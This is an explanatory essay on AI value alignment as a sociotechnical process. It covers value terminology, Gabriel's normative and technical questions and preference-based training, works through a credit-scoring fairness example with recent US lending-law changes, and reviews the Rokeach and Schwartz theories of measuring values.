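# Value Alignment as a Sociotechnical Process: From Human Values to AI Behaviour

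## What value alignment means

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values. *AI Value Alignment* (2024), a World Economic Forum white paper, gives the example of a hospital AI system that helps with diagnosis and recommends treatments, while a doctor makes the final decision. The system must respect patient autonomy, so if a patient chooses a milder treatment because of personal beliefs, it should explain the risks and benefits without pressing for the stronger one. It must also keep health records private and treat patients fairly, whatever their race, gender or income.

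Nobody can program "respect autonomy" directly, so the World Economic Forum's contributors translate each value into something a hospital can check. Autonomy leads to a norm (respect patients' choices in treatment plans), then to a requirement (a decision tool that takes the patient's input and gives information tailored to it), and then to a validation, which includes a survey of patient satisfaction. For privacy, engineers encrypt the data and auditors test the security. Fairness requires varied training data and bias metrics, once somebody has chosen which measure of fairness applies.

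Researchers use the term "contextualisation" for this work of deciding what an abstract value requires in a particular setting. Every step involves judgement, and some of the steps above look unreliable. A satisfaction survey is a weak test of autonomy, because a patient whom the doctor has gently steered may still be satisfied. Even the norm needs interpreting, since in some cultures the family shares in the decision.

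### Values, goals, preferences, norms and practices

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed the research on the subject and found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI system should align with. Authors often do not specify this at all. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, collected 281 papers from language-technology research and had annotators label what the researchers in each paper tried to align. The most common label was "underspecified".

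The words name different things, as a single case can show. A surgeon recommends an operation to a seventy-eight-year-old woman, and she declines.

| Term | Meaning | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Value | An abstract, lasting idea of what is important, which guides judgement across many situations | Independence |
| Goal | A specific outcome that a person pursues, in given circumstances, for the sake of a value | To stay in her own house and cook for her children each month |
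| Preference | A ranking of one option or outcome above another, which may or may not reflect a value | Tablets over the operation |
| Norm | A shared expectation about how to act in a role or setting, usually with approval or sanction behind it | Her surgeon must accept the refusal |
| Practice | A concrete, customary way of acting through which people express a value in a particular place and time | The consent conversation and its form |

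The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) separates values from norms and attitudes on the grounds that values transcend specific actions and situations. A patient who values her independence may prefer tablets to surgery. Her independence also bears on whether she gives up driving or lets a carer into the house, while her preference for tablets covers only the options in front of her. If the surgeon offered a smaller operation, she might well accept it without any change in her values. In *Understanding Surgery Refusal in Patients with Colorectal Liver Metastases*, a study of people whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, several patients who disliked the idea of large or open surgery hoped for a smaller intervention. Many others were worn out by treatment. Because patients can refuse surgery for such different reasons, an AI system that stored "refuses surgery" as what a patient values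 would give bad advice the next time.

She probably values a long life too. Her value priority, meaning how important she considers one value compared with others, decides the matter.

Clinicians have a routine for working through these levels. *Precision medicine for older adults with multimorbidity* (Oyedotun, Anjorin and colleagues, 2026) describes values as "the reasons behind the goals people set." *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults* (Tinetti, Costello and colleagues, 2021) studied 163 patients at a primary care practice in Connecticut, all aged 65 or over with at least three chronic conditions. A trained facilitator began with values, using questions such as "When you have a good day, what happens?", on the grounds that values tend to stay stable while goals shift with health. The facilitator helped each patient turn those values into up to three specific goals,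 and then asked which treatments the patient found helpful or burdensome. The patients named 459 goals. About a quarter involved activities with family and friends, and only four people named a goal about managing their health or living longer. That last number was lower because facilitators asked for activities. Nearly all the patients were also White, which limits how far the results generalise. Still, a recommendation system built to maximise survival would pursue an aim that few of these patients named.

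Norms differ from values because they bind people regardless of what those people value. For example, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them in *Decision making and consent* to respect a patient's right to decide. Doctors may not assume that a patient lacks mental capacity merely because the patient's choice seems unwise.

People can continue a practice after it has stopped serving the value behind it. *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a review of qualitative studies, describes patients who signed the consent form as a routine step, with little thought, and some who agreed to treatment they did not understand. A machine that learned from hospital records that autonomy means a signed form would have learned the practice but not the value.

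### The normative question and the technical question

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) divided the problem in two. The technical question is how to make a system reliably follow the values chosen for it, for example how to keep the hospital's system from drifting towards whichever treatment has the best survival figures. The normative question is which values those should be and who decides, for example whether the system should ever favour survival over independence when the patient has expressed no view.

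Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical question first and load whatever values society settles on later. He starts with reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This closely resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It fits rights much less well. A patient's right to refuse treatment rules out certain actions, however much good they would do in total, and that may be hard to guarantee in a system that optimises a total. The choice of method may therefore influence the choice of values before anyone has debated it. Gabriel offered this as a possibility, and it applies less strongly to language models, which can be given principles in words. But the concern remains, because developers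 still train those models by maximising a score.

Gabriel argues that having a machine learn values from people does not remove the normative question, because somebody must still choose whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out people who behave cruelly. Facts about what people do, or even what they believe, do not settle what anyone ought to do, since the people could be mistaken.

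Even aligning one machine with one person requires choosing a target. Gabriel distinguishes six: the person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those her behaviour shows), informed preferences (those she would have if rational and well informed), interests, and values. A case in *Decision-Making Capacity to Refuse Treatment at the End of Life* shows how instructions and intentions can differ. A hospital patient, Mrs P., said, "I just want to go home." Taken literally, she was refusing treatment. She may have meant only that she missed her nursing home. If so, caring for her there could have met her wish.

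Each later target on Gabriel's list fixes a fault in an earlier one but has faults of its own. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Behaviour is ambiguous because many different sets of aims could explain it, and people who have had little often learn not to want more. A fully informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests come closer, but I am not entitled to steal just because stealing may be in my interest. Gabriel settles on values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or society. Moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system could follow a patient's direction unless doing so would harm someone else. That leaves open whose principles to use. Because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about which moral theory is true, Gabriel thinks we should look for fair procedures for choosing principles.

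Much current technical work aims to align AI with preferences, using preference-based training. Judges, who may be people or another AI model, compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices. This is a function *r* that gives any output a number, and in the common version the probability that a judge picks output A over output B rises with the gap *r*(A) − *r*(B). Finally, the developers adjust the AI model over many rounds so that its outputs score well. The method is practical because, as McKinlay and colleagues note, people find it easier to express a preference than to define a goal. However, the comparisons don't record the judges' reasons. Dönmez and Falenska place 75 of their 281 papers in a group that treats alignment as combining and optimising preferences, and observe that these papers typically capture values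 and norms only indirectly, through the ratings.

### The system around the machine

A sociotechnical system, such as a hospital, consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. Suppose a hospital's AI model gives a balanced account of an operation and its alternatives, but the clinic allows eight minutes for each appointment and the doctor reads out only the first line. This undermines the patient's autonomy, and no change to the model would fix the problem.

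In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) pointed out that most technical discussion concerned one person and one agent, and called for serious thought about alignment with whole societies. McKinlay and colleagues similarly found that most papers in their review dealt with alignment between just two agents. They also argue that alignment beyond two agents has become more pressing because, while older systems did bounded tasks with largely predictable effects, newer ones are general and opaque, and can behave in ways their designers did not intend even when the designers have stated their objectives explicitly.

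### Alignment as a process

The review deserves a closer look, because its authors set out to replace the field's loose definitions with a better one. McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in November 2023 for English-language computer science papers. The search returned 734. Screening left 128, and the bibliographies of those supplied another 44, for a total of 172. A single coder analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 and then coded 85 of them in full, choosing papers about how to build aligned systems. The coder started without categories, labelled passages as they seemed relevant, and grouped the labels into six themes:

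- the motives for the research and the approaches to it
- the challenges, above all stating priorities and putting ethical theories into practice
- values themselves, including how they change and how to combine them
- cognitive processes in humans and AI
- teamwork between humans and artificial agents
- the design and development of aligned systems

Another coder might have drawn the boundaries differently. The authors acknowledge that their sources and their own team were mainly Western, and their search predates most of the work on aligning large language models. They looked at some later papers and saw the same problems, which is reassuring but much less thorough than repeating the review. Even with these limitations, the literature shows a notable imbalance, with researchers concentrating on the technical problem of learning rewards. Work on the normative side was rarer and seldom produced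 a usable procedure.

McKinlay and colleagues use the themes to define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". It aims to express abstract values and put them into effect in diverse contexts, within the cognitive limits of humans and machines and amid the conflicting demands of different groups. The process has two stages. In the first, identification and operationalisation, people communicate and negotiate their values and make them usable for decisions. In the second, calibration, people and machines detect and correct misalignment. The process moves back and forth between the two stages because a correction may reveal a value, or a group of people, that everyone had overlooked.

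Value alignment is broader than the everyday idea of making an AI obey. In a hospital, the patient, the doctor and the management may want different things, so it can be unclear whom the AI should obey. People also struggle to state their values except through concrete examples, which makes it hard to express those values as orders. Orders can also become outdated. A social media user who once wanted entertainment may later want to protect her mental health, while the recommendation system keeps serving what she used to click on. Long use of a system may also change what its users value.

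Strict obedience can serve even a lone user badly. McKinlay and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Milli and colleagues in which agents that tried to support people's underlying preferences performed better than obedient ones when people gave imperfect orders. In another 2017 study, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that human–robot teams did better when the robot adapted to how cooperative its partner was than when it always complied. These results do not give machines licence to override people, because the gain in the first study depends on reading the person correctly. A machine that overrules a patient on a wrong guess harms her more than one that simply obeys.

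If alignment is a process that never finishes, there is no obvious point at which anyone can certify a system as aligned. McKinlay and colleagues accept this, and add that some misalignment is tolerable. It is acceptable for an image generator to bore some users with harmless pictures but not for a system to push one group towards harsher prison sentences, and deciding where to draw the line between such cases is itself a value judgement.

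In outline, the work runs as follows, with social and technical tasks at every step:

1. Researchers define values and measure how much each one matters to people.
2. They separate each value from the local practices that express it.
3. They estimate which values the people concerned hold, and how strongly, from what those people say and do (value inference). They then combine the priorities of several people into one basis for decisions (aggregation).
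4. Designers turn the values into motivators, representations that make an action more or less attractive to an agent when it chooses.
5. Where the system is a language model, developers train it towards values that somebody has written down.
6. Testers check whether its behaviour matches those values.
7. After deployment, operators watch for drift and revise the values, the rules or the system, which can send the work back to any earlier step.

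## Why value alignment needs both social and technical methods

A bank wants its credit-scoring model to treat two groups of applicants fairly. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan. If the model predicts perfectly, the bank approves exactly the 100 people who would repay. Every decision is correct, but group B's approval rate is 40%, only two-thirds of group A's 60%.

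This figure is the disparate impact ratio, which the World Economic Forum's contributors suggest as a measure for auditing credit-scoring systems. The perfect model's ratio is below 0.8, which is a common warning sign in US discrimination practice. Lawyers call this threshold the four-fifths rule, though it is only a rule of thumb and began in hiring rather than lending.

### What it costs to pass the test

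If the bank keeps approving all 60 people in group A, it needs 48 approvals in group B to reach 0.8, and the extra eight people will default. Alternatively, it could refuse ten people in group A who would have repaid, since 40 ÷ 50 is also 0.8. It could also combine the two approaches. With *x* extra approvals in group B and *y* extra refusals in group A, the bank reaches 0.8 exactly when *x* + 0.8*y* = 8.

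Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $100 and a default costs it $500. Approving the eight defaulters costs $4,000, while refusing the ten good borrowers costs $1,000. A bank that cared only about profit and the threshold would therefore refuse the ten, which helps nobody in group B. It would make the same choice whenever a default costs more than 1.25 times what a repaid loan earns. This is nearly always the case in practice, because a bank can lose most of the sum it lent.

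| Lending policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Approved, will default | Refused, would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve eight more in B | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| Refuse ten more in A | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0 | 10 |
| Less accurate model | 66 | 54 | 0.82 | 30 | 10 |

The less accurate model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. It passes the test that the perfect model fails, even though it predicts much worse. To see why, let *r* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of repayers approved, and *f* the share of defaulters approved. The group's approval rate is then *tr* + *f*(1 − *r*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is (*t* − *f*)(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>). If the groups repay at different rates,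 the gap closes only when *t* equals *f*, which means that the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers and is useless.

Other measures of fairness lead to different conclusions. One is the approval rate among people who would repay, which is 100% in both groups under the perfect model. Another is the repayment rate among approved borrowers. This is also 100% in both groups under the perfect model, but when the bank approves eight more people in group B, it drops to 83% in that group and stays at 100% in group A. Those eight people also end up with debts they cannot pay.

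The arithmetic shows that the bank cannot satisfy every measure, but the bank needs more than arithmetic to decide which one to give up. Someone who thinks a fair lender judges each applicant on the likelihood of repayment will be content with 0.67. Someone who thinks group B repays less often because earlier lenders and employers shut its members out will see 0.67 as continuing that exclusion, and may accept some defaults to end it. The two can disagree about this even if they agree on every number in the table. The table also gives no reason to choose a threshold of 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9. The World Economic Forum's contributors ask what threshold of bias is acceptable, and conclude that validating alignment requires societal agreement.

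### Who changes the measure

Such agreement can break down. US credit regulations long prohibited lending policies that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, a principle called disparate impact. A ratio of 0.67 did not break the law by itself, and a bank with a perfect model would have had an excellent defence, but it might still have had to present it. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed the principle from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had never before taken the position, in nearly 50 years of the Act, that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau adopted the proposal despite receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

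The Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advised lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they were still liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The second suit against the rule came on 29 October, when the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the bureau's changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

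The legal standing of banks' models changed on 21 July without the banks having to change any code. A mortgage model and a credit-card model with identical ratios may now face different legal tests, and engineers cannot tell from the data which test is right.

### Agreement without the means to act on it

Suppose legislators, lenders and applicants all agree that the bank should approve an equal share of the people in each group who would repay. The bank still has to find out who those people are, and it sees repayment only from people it has lent to. When its model wrongly rejects someone, there is no loan whose repayment could reveal the error, so the bank's records can look flawless while it turns away good borrowers. To check, it would have to lend to some applicants its model rejects, or use other lenders' records to estimate whether they would repay.

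Even the approval ratio, which requires no repayment data, takes a fair amount of data to estimate. If an auditor treats the 100 applicants in each group as a sample of everyone who might apply, the ratio of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.89, so the auditor could not rule out a true ratio above 0.8. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the interval narrows to about 0.61 to 0.73, which is clearly below 0.8.

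Then somebody has to fix the model. The easiest way is to set a lower cut-off score for group B, but this treats applicants differently because of their group, which lawyers call disparate treatment. That remains a concern for lenders under the amended rule. A better fix is to find information, such as a record of rent payments, that identifies reliable borrowers whom the old score missed. This is ordinary technical work, and it is still needed after people agree on what is fair.

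### How researchers handle the choice

A bank's fairness score tells the public very little unless the bank names the measure and the groups. Two recent audits suggest that alignment researchers often leave out similar details when they discuss values.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four influential papers, and ranked them by citation count. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered questions about how it treated values. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. Although 90% treated values as measurable, 79% neither defined nor described the term, and 91% referred to no specific group whose values a system should follow. Only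 29 papers stated how many people had rated the model's outputs.

The result about preferences is partly due to how the papers were sampled. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and researchers who cite them are likely to work on preference-based training. The 82% therefore describes the well-cited literature around that method, not all alignment research. This objection applies less to the figure for missing definitions, since a researcher can use preference data and still explain what a value is.

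The annotators also agreed much more often on some questions than on others. Their answers matched 89% of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, 86% on preferences versus principles, and 75% on whether a paper defined values at all. They matched only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so Smart and colleagues' finding that 53% of papers treated values as fixed deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues describe average agreement as around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average 70%.

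Dönmez and Falenska, whose review found that "underspecified" was the most common label for what a system should align with, chose papers differently. They began with 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and August 2025 in the main archive of language-technology research. They used keywords and topic filters to cut these to 790, and annotators then read the titles and abstracts to select the final 281. This method doesn't depend on citations, so it can find work that isn't linked to a few famous papers. It has a different weakness, which is that "underspecified" means only that the abstract didn't state a target, and the full paper may state one.

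Dönmez and Falenska closely read the papers about values, morality and culture, along with a selection from the other groups. They found that researchers often didn't make clear which population mattered or why. Safety researchers frequently took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether criteria developed for one population suited another. In the 45 papers on bias and fairness, researchers usually had a clear target, such as reducing differences in how a model describes men and women, but often didn't state the moral basis for it.

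Because the two samples have different biases, finding vague values and unnamed populations in both is more convincing than finding them in either alone. However, both audits examine what researchers write. It would be well worth testing, as neither audit does, whether systems behave better when the researchers who build them define their terms.

### Solving the technical problem first

Some researchers would reply that they left values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote two examples. In 2018 Leike and colleagues described their method of learning rewards from feedback as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", as long as people could supply enough feedback. In 2023 Burns and colleagues, who studied how weak supervisors might train stronger models, assumed they did not need to settle hard philosophical questions about values first. They aimed to align a superhuman AI researcher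 well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes".

This division of labour has clear advantages. An engineer can write lending software that takes the measure and the threshold as settings. If legislators later raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the bank can change the setting without rewriting the optimiser. The case is stronger still for the more modest aim of avoiding catastrophe, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that an AI system should not cause one. Waiting for moral consensus before working on that problem would be reckless.

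The credit example shows where the separation fails. A bank that planned only for the approval ratio will have stored approvals and refusals. If legislators later ask it to approve equal shares of the people who would repay, it won't know which rejected applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them. The bank also had to decide at the start which groups to record. If it kept no record of disability and the public comes to worry about disabled applicants, it can't adjust approval rates for that group. So engineers can postpone a choice between values only if they foresaw the options and collected data for each, and deciding which options to prepare for is already a normative question. A system that perfectly met the standard of avoiding catastrophe could still use any of the four lending policies in the table.

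### Can software embody a value?

A more radical objection is that engineers cannot put values into software at all. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, distinguish two meanings of "AI". It can refer to a computational artefact, which consists of algorithms, programs and the machines that run them, or to the whole sociotechnical system, including people. They argue that a string of ones and zeros is the wrong sort of thing to contain a value, and that people attribute values to a system because of its effects.

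The paper's best example comes from a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of how a social network distributed an advertisement for careers in science and technology. Its designers had made the advertisement gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network sold advertising space by auction, and other advertisers had bid up the price of reaching younger women, whom they valued as customers. An engineer who searched the code for prejudice against women would have found an auction that favoured high bidders. The bias came from the auction combined with advertisers' expectations about women's shopping habits.

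The bank example partly supports this analysis. Suppose a large employer opens near group B, and 50 of the group's 100 applicants can now repay. The same perfect model approves those 50, and the ratio rises to 0.83. The bank now passes the four-fifths rule with the same software, so it seems odd to claim that the code was unfair before and is fair now. But changing only the software can also change the result. With the original applicants and the same bank and law, replacing the perfect model with the less accurate one raises the ratio from 0.67 to 0.82, and 30 people receive loans on which they will default. Johnson and Verdicchio don't deny that code contributes to effects, and they allow that a team of engineers may find it useful to say that certain lines represent a value. They object to speaking this way in public debate, where it suggests that better code would be enough.

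Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, defends the idea that artefacts carry values but rejects its best-known version, developed by the philosophers van de Poel and Kroes. In their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value because somebody designed it for that purpose. A sea dyke, for example, embodies safety because engineers built it to keep people safe. Klenk has two main objections. The first is that outsiders usually cannot tell what a designer intended, since many different intentions could lead to the same design. The second is that the account cannot explain how an artefact takes on a new value when people find new uses for it, since nobody can change what the designer intended.

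Klenk instead uses affordances, the actions that an object makes possible or easier for someone in given circumstances. A chair affords sitting to an adult but may be too high for a small child. Klenk says an artefact embodies a value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to respond to positively. The value is negative if there is reason to respond negatively. An assault rifle is morally bad because it lets people kill easily, whatever its inventor intended and even if nobody ever fires it.

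For the bank, *x* is the scoring model and *S* is its lending staff. The conditions *C* include who applies and what the law allows, and *A* is the ability to sort thousands of applicants in seconds, with whatever pattern of refusals the model produces. The new employer changes *C*, so Klenk can accept that the model's value changes while its code does not. He can also condemn a model whose designers meant it to be fair. His disagreement with van de Poel and Kroes resembles the dispute in American credit law between disparate treatment, which depends largely on a lender's reasons for acting, and disparate impact, which depends on effects. Klenk's account fits an effects test better.

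The affordance account has its own problems. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer kills his victim with a spoon, over many years. A spoon does afford killing, but hardly anyone would call it evil, so the account needs a way to weigh likely uses against absurd ones. The bank's model affords both quick loans to reliable borrowers and quick exclusion of most of group B. Klenk's definition includes both, but somebody still has to decide how much each matters. Johnson and Verdicchio add that affordances depend on the user as well as the object, so it is a mistake to place them inside the artefact. They also warn that focusing on users can lead us to overlook other people whom a system affects. At the bank, the lending staff use the software, while the person who goes without a loan may never see it.

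Klenk answers that a property can depend on circumstances and still belong to the object, just as a person can be prone to panic in confined spaces without ever entering one. The disagreement makes little difference to someone auditing a credit model, because on both accounts the auditor must examine the model together with its users, its applicants and the conditions in which it operates. Klenk's account has the practical advantage that the auditor can state those conditions in advance and assess the model before the bank uses it. Johnson and Verdicchio give the auditor a reason to assess it again afterwards, since the conditions may have changed.

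### Aligning the institution as well

If the bank is part of the system, its aims need to be examined too. When the bank meets the four-fifths rule by refusing ten good borrowers, its model may be doing exactly what the bank wants. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an AI system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. They therefore call for aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time.

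They give three reasons why this is difficult. First, incentives at one level distort values at another. On a social media platform, for instance, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users, then a quarterly revenue figure. Second, shared goals can be hard to discover or express. Schools chase test scores partly because voters and politicians argue about scores, and nobody states the aim of educating creative or well-rounded citizens. Third, democratic correction takes years, while technology changes quickly.

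In the bank's case, incentives distort the goal of treating group B fairly. It becomes a target of reaching 0.8, then of reaching 0.8 as cheaply as possible, by which point group B gains nothing. Retraining the model will not fix this if the bank's managers keep rewarding the cheapest route. A regulator could fix it, for example by requiring banks to report how many creditworthy people they refuse. Institutions can also act outside the model. American lenders have run special purpose credit programmes, some of which aim to widen access to credit for groups with a history of exclusion. Rouzer points out that the regulator's 2026 rule restricts these programmes too.

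That rule also complicates the complaint about slow correction. The bureau proposed it in November 2025 and put it into effect eight months later, which is fast for a change to a decades-old policy. Most commenters opposed it. Faster institutions will follow public values more closely only if they also listen better, and people will still disagree about whether a given change was a correction.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured representations that would separate lasting values from passing wants and record the reasons behind those values. A thick model of fair lending might store the reason for the 0.8 target, such as undoing past exclusion, so that neither a bank nor its software could count ten needless refusals as progress. They say their approach imposes no single vision of a good life, but somebody still has to judge which wants count as values and which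 as fads or addictions, and people will contest that judgement. They also acknowledge that the work is "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. At present, the case for including institutions is much stronger than the case for doing so through thick models.

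## How Rokeach and Schwartz define and measure values

Developers who want an AI system to respect lasting values need a way to identify them. Psychologists worked on this problem long before AI alignment existed, and Allport and Vernon proposed six types of value in 1931. Alignment researchers draw more on two later psychologists, Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz. Rokeach asked people to rank values, while Schwartz worked out which values are compatible and which conflict.

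### Rokeach's two lists

Rokeach thought that a person has many thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values. An attitude is a set of beliefs about one object or situation, such as a particular tax. Hollen, whose dissertation was part of the same series of studies at Michigan State University, reports that Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that a specific way of acting or end state is preferable. Rokeach believed that these few values determine many or all of a person's attitudes, as well as their behaviour.

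Rokeach split values into terminal values, which are end states such as freedom, equality or family security, and instrumental values, which are ways of acting such as honesty, obedience or courage. The Rokeach Value Survey, which he set out in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), contains 18 of each. Respondents rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

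Hardly anyone is against freedom or honesty, so people who rate values tend to mark most of them as important. Ranking prevents this. A respondent who ranks 18 values decides which value matters more in each of 153 pairs (18 × 17 ÷ 2). Her ranks always add up to 171, so she can move equality up the list only by moving another value down.

Ranking values loses detail. A respondent's ranks don't show whether she would go to prison for her first value or only mildly prefers it to her second. If she considers freedom and equality equally important, she still has to put one above the other. Someone who thinks salvation is a delusion and someone who believes in it but cares more about the other 17 values will both rank it last. Because respondents rank the two lists separately, their ranks also don't show whether they would lie to protect their families, a choice between an instrumental value (honesty)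 and a terminal one (family security).

The fixed total also biases correlations between values downward. If the ranks of every value are equally spread out across respondents, the correlations between pairs of values must average −1/17, or about −0.06, even if everyone orders the list at random. A slight negative correlation between freedom and equality may therefore result only from the ranking method.

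Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) instead criticize Rokeach's lists and other early catalogues as "more or less arbitrary", because nothing in them explains why these values were included or how they relate to one another.

### Changing values by showing people their own rankings

Starting in the summer of 1966, Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State ran experiments that tried to change people's values. Social psychologists at the time usually did this by inducing a person to act against her attitudes or by telling her that people who mattered to her disagreed with her. Rokeach instead showed people inconsistencies in their own values and attitudes that they hadn't noticed.

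Suppose a student ranks freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter shows her this ranking beside other students' average ranking, and suggests that people who answer this way care more about their own freedom than about other people's. If she thinks of herself as fair-minded, she may become dissatisfied with herself. Rokeach expected lasting change to come from this conflict between how a person sees herself and how she sees what she has done, and not from a logical clash between two of her beliefs alone.

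According to McLellan, the procedure raised people's rankings of equality and freedom. His Michigan State dissertation examined which part of it caused the change, focusing on three: feedback on participants' own rankings, feedback on their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation. He first tested participants' values, racial attitudes and moral reasoning. Three weeks later he randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the treatment or to a control condition, and four weeks after that he tested their values and racial attitudes again.

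A control group and random assignment rule out the possibility that people's rankings drifted on their own or changed because they took the survey twice, but they don't rule out compliance. After four weeks, participants still remember what the experimenter thought of people who care little about equality, and they may rank equality higher without caring about it any more than before.

Either way, the experiments suggest that an interactive system could affect the answers it uses to measure people's values. An assistant that reports a user's priorities back to her, compares them with other people's and adds a comment would supply all three of McLellan's ingredients. Her later answers would then be a poor check on whether the assistant had understood her originally.

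### Schwartz's circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives them from three requirements for survival: people must meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups going. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people who never restrained their impulses would hurt each other and their groups would fall apart. Since the requirements are the same everywhere, Schwartz expects people in every culture to recognise the resulting values.

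Schwartz derived ten values, which he and his colleagues divided more finely into 19 in 2012. The table lists the ten in their order around a circle, on which the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Group | Narrower values since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance, resources |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
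| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Stimulation |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought, action |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Self-transcendence | Tolerance, concern, nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability |
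| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation | Tradition |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation | Rules, interpersonal |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation | Personal, societal |

The list of 19 also includes face (protecting one's public image), which lies between power and security, and humility, which lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

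Values sit close together on the circle if people can pursue them in the same action, and far apart if pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Take a teacher who is offered the headship of a school in another city. Accepting would serve both achievement and power, which are neighbours. If her father needs her at home, accepting would also conflict with benevolence, which is across the circle from achievement. The novelty of the move would serve stimulation but conflict with security. Schwartz summarises these conflicts as two dimensions, self-enhancement versus self-transcendence and openness to change versus conservation.

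The circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into as many values as suits their purpose. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, give a good reason for finer divisions. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who placed a high value on the security of society were much more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but concern for personal safety did not predict this view. A system that stored only "security" would not distinguish between two groups who see immigration very differently.

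The circle also implies that if an attitude or behaviour correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle to a lowest point. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) reports figures from the 2012 European Social Survey that can test this. The survey asked 54,673 adults in 29 countries how religious they were. Religiosity had a correlation of 0.30 with tradition. In one direction, the correlation fell to 0.12 for conformity, 0.11 for security, −0.04 for both power and achievement, and −0.18 for hedonism. In the other direction, it fell to 0.02 for benevolence, 0.01 for universalism, −0.13 for self-direction, −0.14 for stimulation, and −0.18 for hedonism. The high correlation with tradition is unsurprising, because Schwartz's definition of tradition mentions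 religion. The steady decline on both sides is much better evidence for the theory, since nothing in the definition of stimulation, for example, concerns religion.

### Two kinds of questionnaire

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, resembles Rokeach's. Respondents rate 57 abstract items, each with a short explanation in brackets, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance), with −1 for items opposed to their values. Respondents first choose their most and least important values as anchors for rating the rest. Unlike Rokeach's respondents, they can give two values the same score, show how strongly they feel, and reject a value outright.

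The survey worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, for instance "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how much this person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The word "values" never appears, and people can answer without having put their own values into words. Two of the six options express difference and four express similarity, because people tend to think they should consider values important and so use the upper end of the scale more.

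Respondents compare the person in the portrait with themselves. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that if respondents instead compared themselves with the portrait, they might think about prominent parts of their self-image that have nothing to do with the value.

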